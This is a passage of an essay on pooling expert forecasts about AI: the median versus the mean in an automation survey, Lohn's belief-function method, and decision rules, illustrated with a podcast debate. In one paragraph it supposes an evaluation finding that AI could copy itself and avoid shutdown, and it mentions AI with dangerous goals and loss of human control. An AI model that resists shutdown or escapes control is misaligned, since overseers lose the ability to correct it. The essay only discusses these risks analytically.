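The geometric mean of odds did not work either, because many respondents gave probabilities of 0% or 100%. A single 0% makes the pooled odds zero, a single 100% makes them infinite, and if both appear, the result is undefined. An analyst could replace extreme answers with, say, 1% and 99%, but the result would depend heavily on the cut-off. For these data, the arithmetic mean roughly matched the geometric mean of odds with answers below 10% raised to 10% and answers above 90% lowered to 90%.

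Adamczewski settled on the median, mainly because it gives the same curve whether the analyst takes the middle probability for each year or the middle year for each probability. He has "very low" confidence that it is better than the arithmetic mean. He also merged the questions about tasks and occupations, giving them equal weight. These are the years by which the different analyses reach each probability:

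| Analysis | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, new method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The organisers had published 2116 for occupations. The 2110 comes from the new calculation.)

The best-known date therefore moved from 2047 to 2073 without any new respondents. Using the median doesn't account for all 26 years, because adding the later occupation forecasts would have delayed the date under any rule for combining them. But the combined change is far larger than the roughly 0.6 years by which noise shifted the average in the earlier example.

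The median also makes the field look more certain. The new forecast takes 55 years to go from a 20% chance to an 80% chance, compared with 79 years for tasks alone under the original method, even though the experts had not become more confident or moved closer together. The arithmetic mean spreads out when some people expect early dates and others late ones, while the median ignores how far away the extremes are. Adamczewski found one large cluster of respondents near 0% and another near 100% on the chance that machines could do every occupation by 2080 or by 2100.

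He therefore recommends publishing the range of opinion as well as the combined forecast. The middle half of respondents gave a 1% to 60% chance that all tasks or occupations would be automatable by 2048, and a 25% to 100% chance by 2103. But publishing several results doesn't ensure that readers will see them all. Of the first 20 articles he found citing the 2023 survey, seven reported a date for full automation. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one also gave the much later date for occupations.

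### What a single number hides

Readers can also misunderstand what an average measures. LEAP's experts, for example, expected on average that 23% of the panel would choose the "rapid" scenario, which is different from giving that scenario a 23% probability.

Very different opinions could produce the same 23% average. If every expert were certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", they would all expect most of their colleagues to reject it. If 23% of the experts were certain that everyone would choose it and the rest were certain that nobody would, the panel would be split into two camps. If each expert saw a 23% chance that the whole panel would choose it, the figure would be close to a probability of the scenario itself. The Forecasting Research Institute has corrected its wording to state what the number measures, but only the experts' individual answers and their reasons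 for them could show which case is closest to the truth.

Keith (1996) argued in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?*, a paper in a climate change journal, that analysts should not combine experts' opinions when the experts hold different models of how the world works. The share of experts who hold a model is not the probability that the model is right, so an average of their opinions may not be a reasonable estimate of anything.

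Suppose half of a rescue team believes a missing hiker went into the northern valley, and half believes the hiker went into the southern one. The average of their location estimates is on the ridge between the valleys, where nobody thinks the hiker is. Averaging their probabilities is better, because it gives each valley a 50% chance. But that figure still omits each side's reasons, which the searchers need in order to decide what to look for next.

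The 10% average for the two camps on AI has similar problems. Almost nobody in the example believes the risk is 10%, and an outsider who keeps only the average can't work out how much to change it in response to news. If METR found that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, an outsider who had kept the two views separate could raise the concerned camp's weight from 50% to 96%, as in the earlier calculation. Even if that camp kept its estimate at 20%, the outsider's overall estimate would rise from 10% to about 19%.

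The camps may also recommend different precautions, since the concerned group worried most about AI systems with dangerous goals of their own and the sceptics worried more about people misusing AI. A government could not tell from an average of their total risk estimates which of these dangers to guard against.

One alternative to an aggregate forecast is to publish the distribution of answers, as Adamczewski does. Another is to report each camp's forecast with its reasons and the evidence that would favour one camp over the other. Both are usually more informative than an aggregate, though they take more effort to read. An outsider can still reasonably average two models, weighted by how plausible each seems, but the result is a personal probability and shouldn't be presented as the consensus of the field.

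### Ranges and degrees of ignorance

Some analysts would rather not ask for a single probability. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) argues that uncertainty about AI catastrophe comes mostly from ignorance rather than randomness, and that a single probability cannot distinguish between the two.

He illustrates this with a die. Someone has seen three of its six faces, one with a star and two blank. The evidence guarantees only one star, so "Belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. Only the two blank faces are ruled out, so the "Plausibility" of a star is 4/6. Someone who had to give a probability might say 1/3, because one of the three faces seen has a star. The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures ignorance and would disappear if the person saw the other three faces.

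Lohn would like experts to say how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe. Their answers give three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C and Plausibility is C + I. He calculates the probability of a catastrophe as C/(C + N), which leaves ignorance out.

The same probability can then describe very different states of mind. An expert with C = 0.25, N = 0.75 and no ignorance gives a probability of 25%, and so does one with C = 0.001, N = 0.003 and I = 0.996. The first has strong evidence that a catastrophe is unlikely. The second knows almost nothing, so for that expert the Plausibility of a catastrophe is 99.7%. Sceptics and concerned experts could even have the same Belief in catastrophe while their probabilities differed by a factor of 250, because they disagreed about the evidence for safety.

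Combining these numbers requires a rule too, and the results can vary just as much. Lohn imagines two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the rest of each opinion is ignorance, neither has any evidence of safety. The combined Belief is 1 − (0.85 × 0.80), or 32%, which is higher than either expert's own figure. If the rest is certainty that there will be no catastrophe, the most common method, Dempster's rule, gives a combined Belief of about 4%. It considers only the cases where the two experts agree:

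(0.15 × 0.20) / (0.15 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.80) ≈ 0.04

This is the same as multiplying their odds. Yager's rule instead treats conflict between the experts as ignorance, and gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Both rules assume that the experts' evidence is independent. For experts who have read the same articles, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which includes the geometric mean of odds.

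Lohn's two extra questions seem worth asking, because an expert who says 5% after finding good evidence of safety should influence an outsider more than one who says it to mean "I have no idea". But they don't remove the main difficulty, since Lohn accepts that Belief and Plausibility are still attempts "to quantify the unknowable". He also accepts that experts have less practice estimating them than estimating probabilities, and that the combination rules can produce strange results.

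A high Plausibility can also be misleading. Lohn suggests that alarmingly large values might lead governments to act more aggressively. Yet any poorly understood outcome will have a high Plausibility, including a disaster that halting AI development might cause. Plausibility alone can't show which of two poorly understood dangers is greater.

### Does a decision need a number?

People who refuse to give a probability may still have to act as if they had one. Suppose a precaution costs $10 billion and would certainly prevent a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. On expected cost alone, the precaution is worth taking if the risk is above 1%. A government that declines to take it is acting as if the risk were below 1%, unless it has some other reason, such as a principle about who must justify restrictions. The government needs to judge whether the risk is above or below 1%, but it doesn't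 need an exact probability.

A range from 0.12% to 20% doesn't settle whether to take the precaution, because the 1% threshold lies inside it. The arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds are both above 1%, so either would support taking the precaution. If the precaution cost $50 billion, the threshold would be 5%, and only the arithmetic mean would be above it.

Belief functions, the mathematics behind Lohn's method, have the same problem when somebody has to choose. Tammet and colleagues describe a common solution, which gives half of the ignorance to each outcome:

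decision probability = Belief + (Plausibility − Belief) / 2

For an expert who knows almost nothing, giving half of the ignorance to extinction produces a forecast of about 50%, twice the 25% from Lohn's formula. The choice of half is also arbitrary, since dividing the future into three outcomes instead of two would change the answer. Separating ignorance from evidence makes an opinion clearer, but someone still has to decide how much the ignorance should count.

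Another approach is to choose the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. If the government pays the $10 billion and the sceptics are right, it has prevented an expected loss of only $1.2 billion, so it has wasted $8.8 billion. If it doesn't pay and the concerned camp is right, it has saved $10 billion but accepted an expected loss of $200 billion, which leaves it $190 billion worse off. Under this rule, it should therefore pay. The rule doesn't require weights for the camps, but it gives great power to whoever holds the most extreme view, however implausible.

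The aggregate matters only when the threshold lies between the camps' estimates. If the precaution cost $1 billion, the threshold would be 0.1% and both camps would favour it, while at $300 billion both would reject it.

In November 2026, for example, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel 2026). They disagreed about the chance of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI research so much that, in Erdil's example, ten years of progress happen in six months. Erdil put the chance at 10% to 20% over the next three years. Kokotajlo thought it was more likely than not. Patel summarises their estimates of the chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029 as about 20% for Erdil and more than 50% for Kokotajlo.

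The choice of rule makes little difference here. For forecasts of 20% and 50%, the arithmetic mean is 35% and the geometric mean of odds gives 33%. More importantly, Patel had expected a debate but found that Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed on much more than he had thought. Both said that the difference between their probabilities was not huge, and that society needs a sensible plan either way. They also agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if making superintelligence go well is likely to require a global treaty. A one-in-five chance of such an upheaval within three years is easily enough to justify making plans, so planning can start before anyone knows whose estimate is better.

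The disagreement between Erdil and Kokotajlo could matter more for drastic measures, such as pausing AI development. Erdil thinks it is too early for a pause, while Kokotajlo expects people to lose control of AI unless the companies slow down substantially. A pause has far greater downsides than a plan, so the probability of an intelligence explosion at which a pause becomes justified could well lie between their two estimates. They also disagreed about how well future AI systems would treat people, which a more precise probability would not settle.
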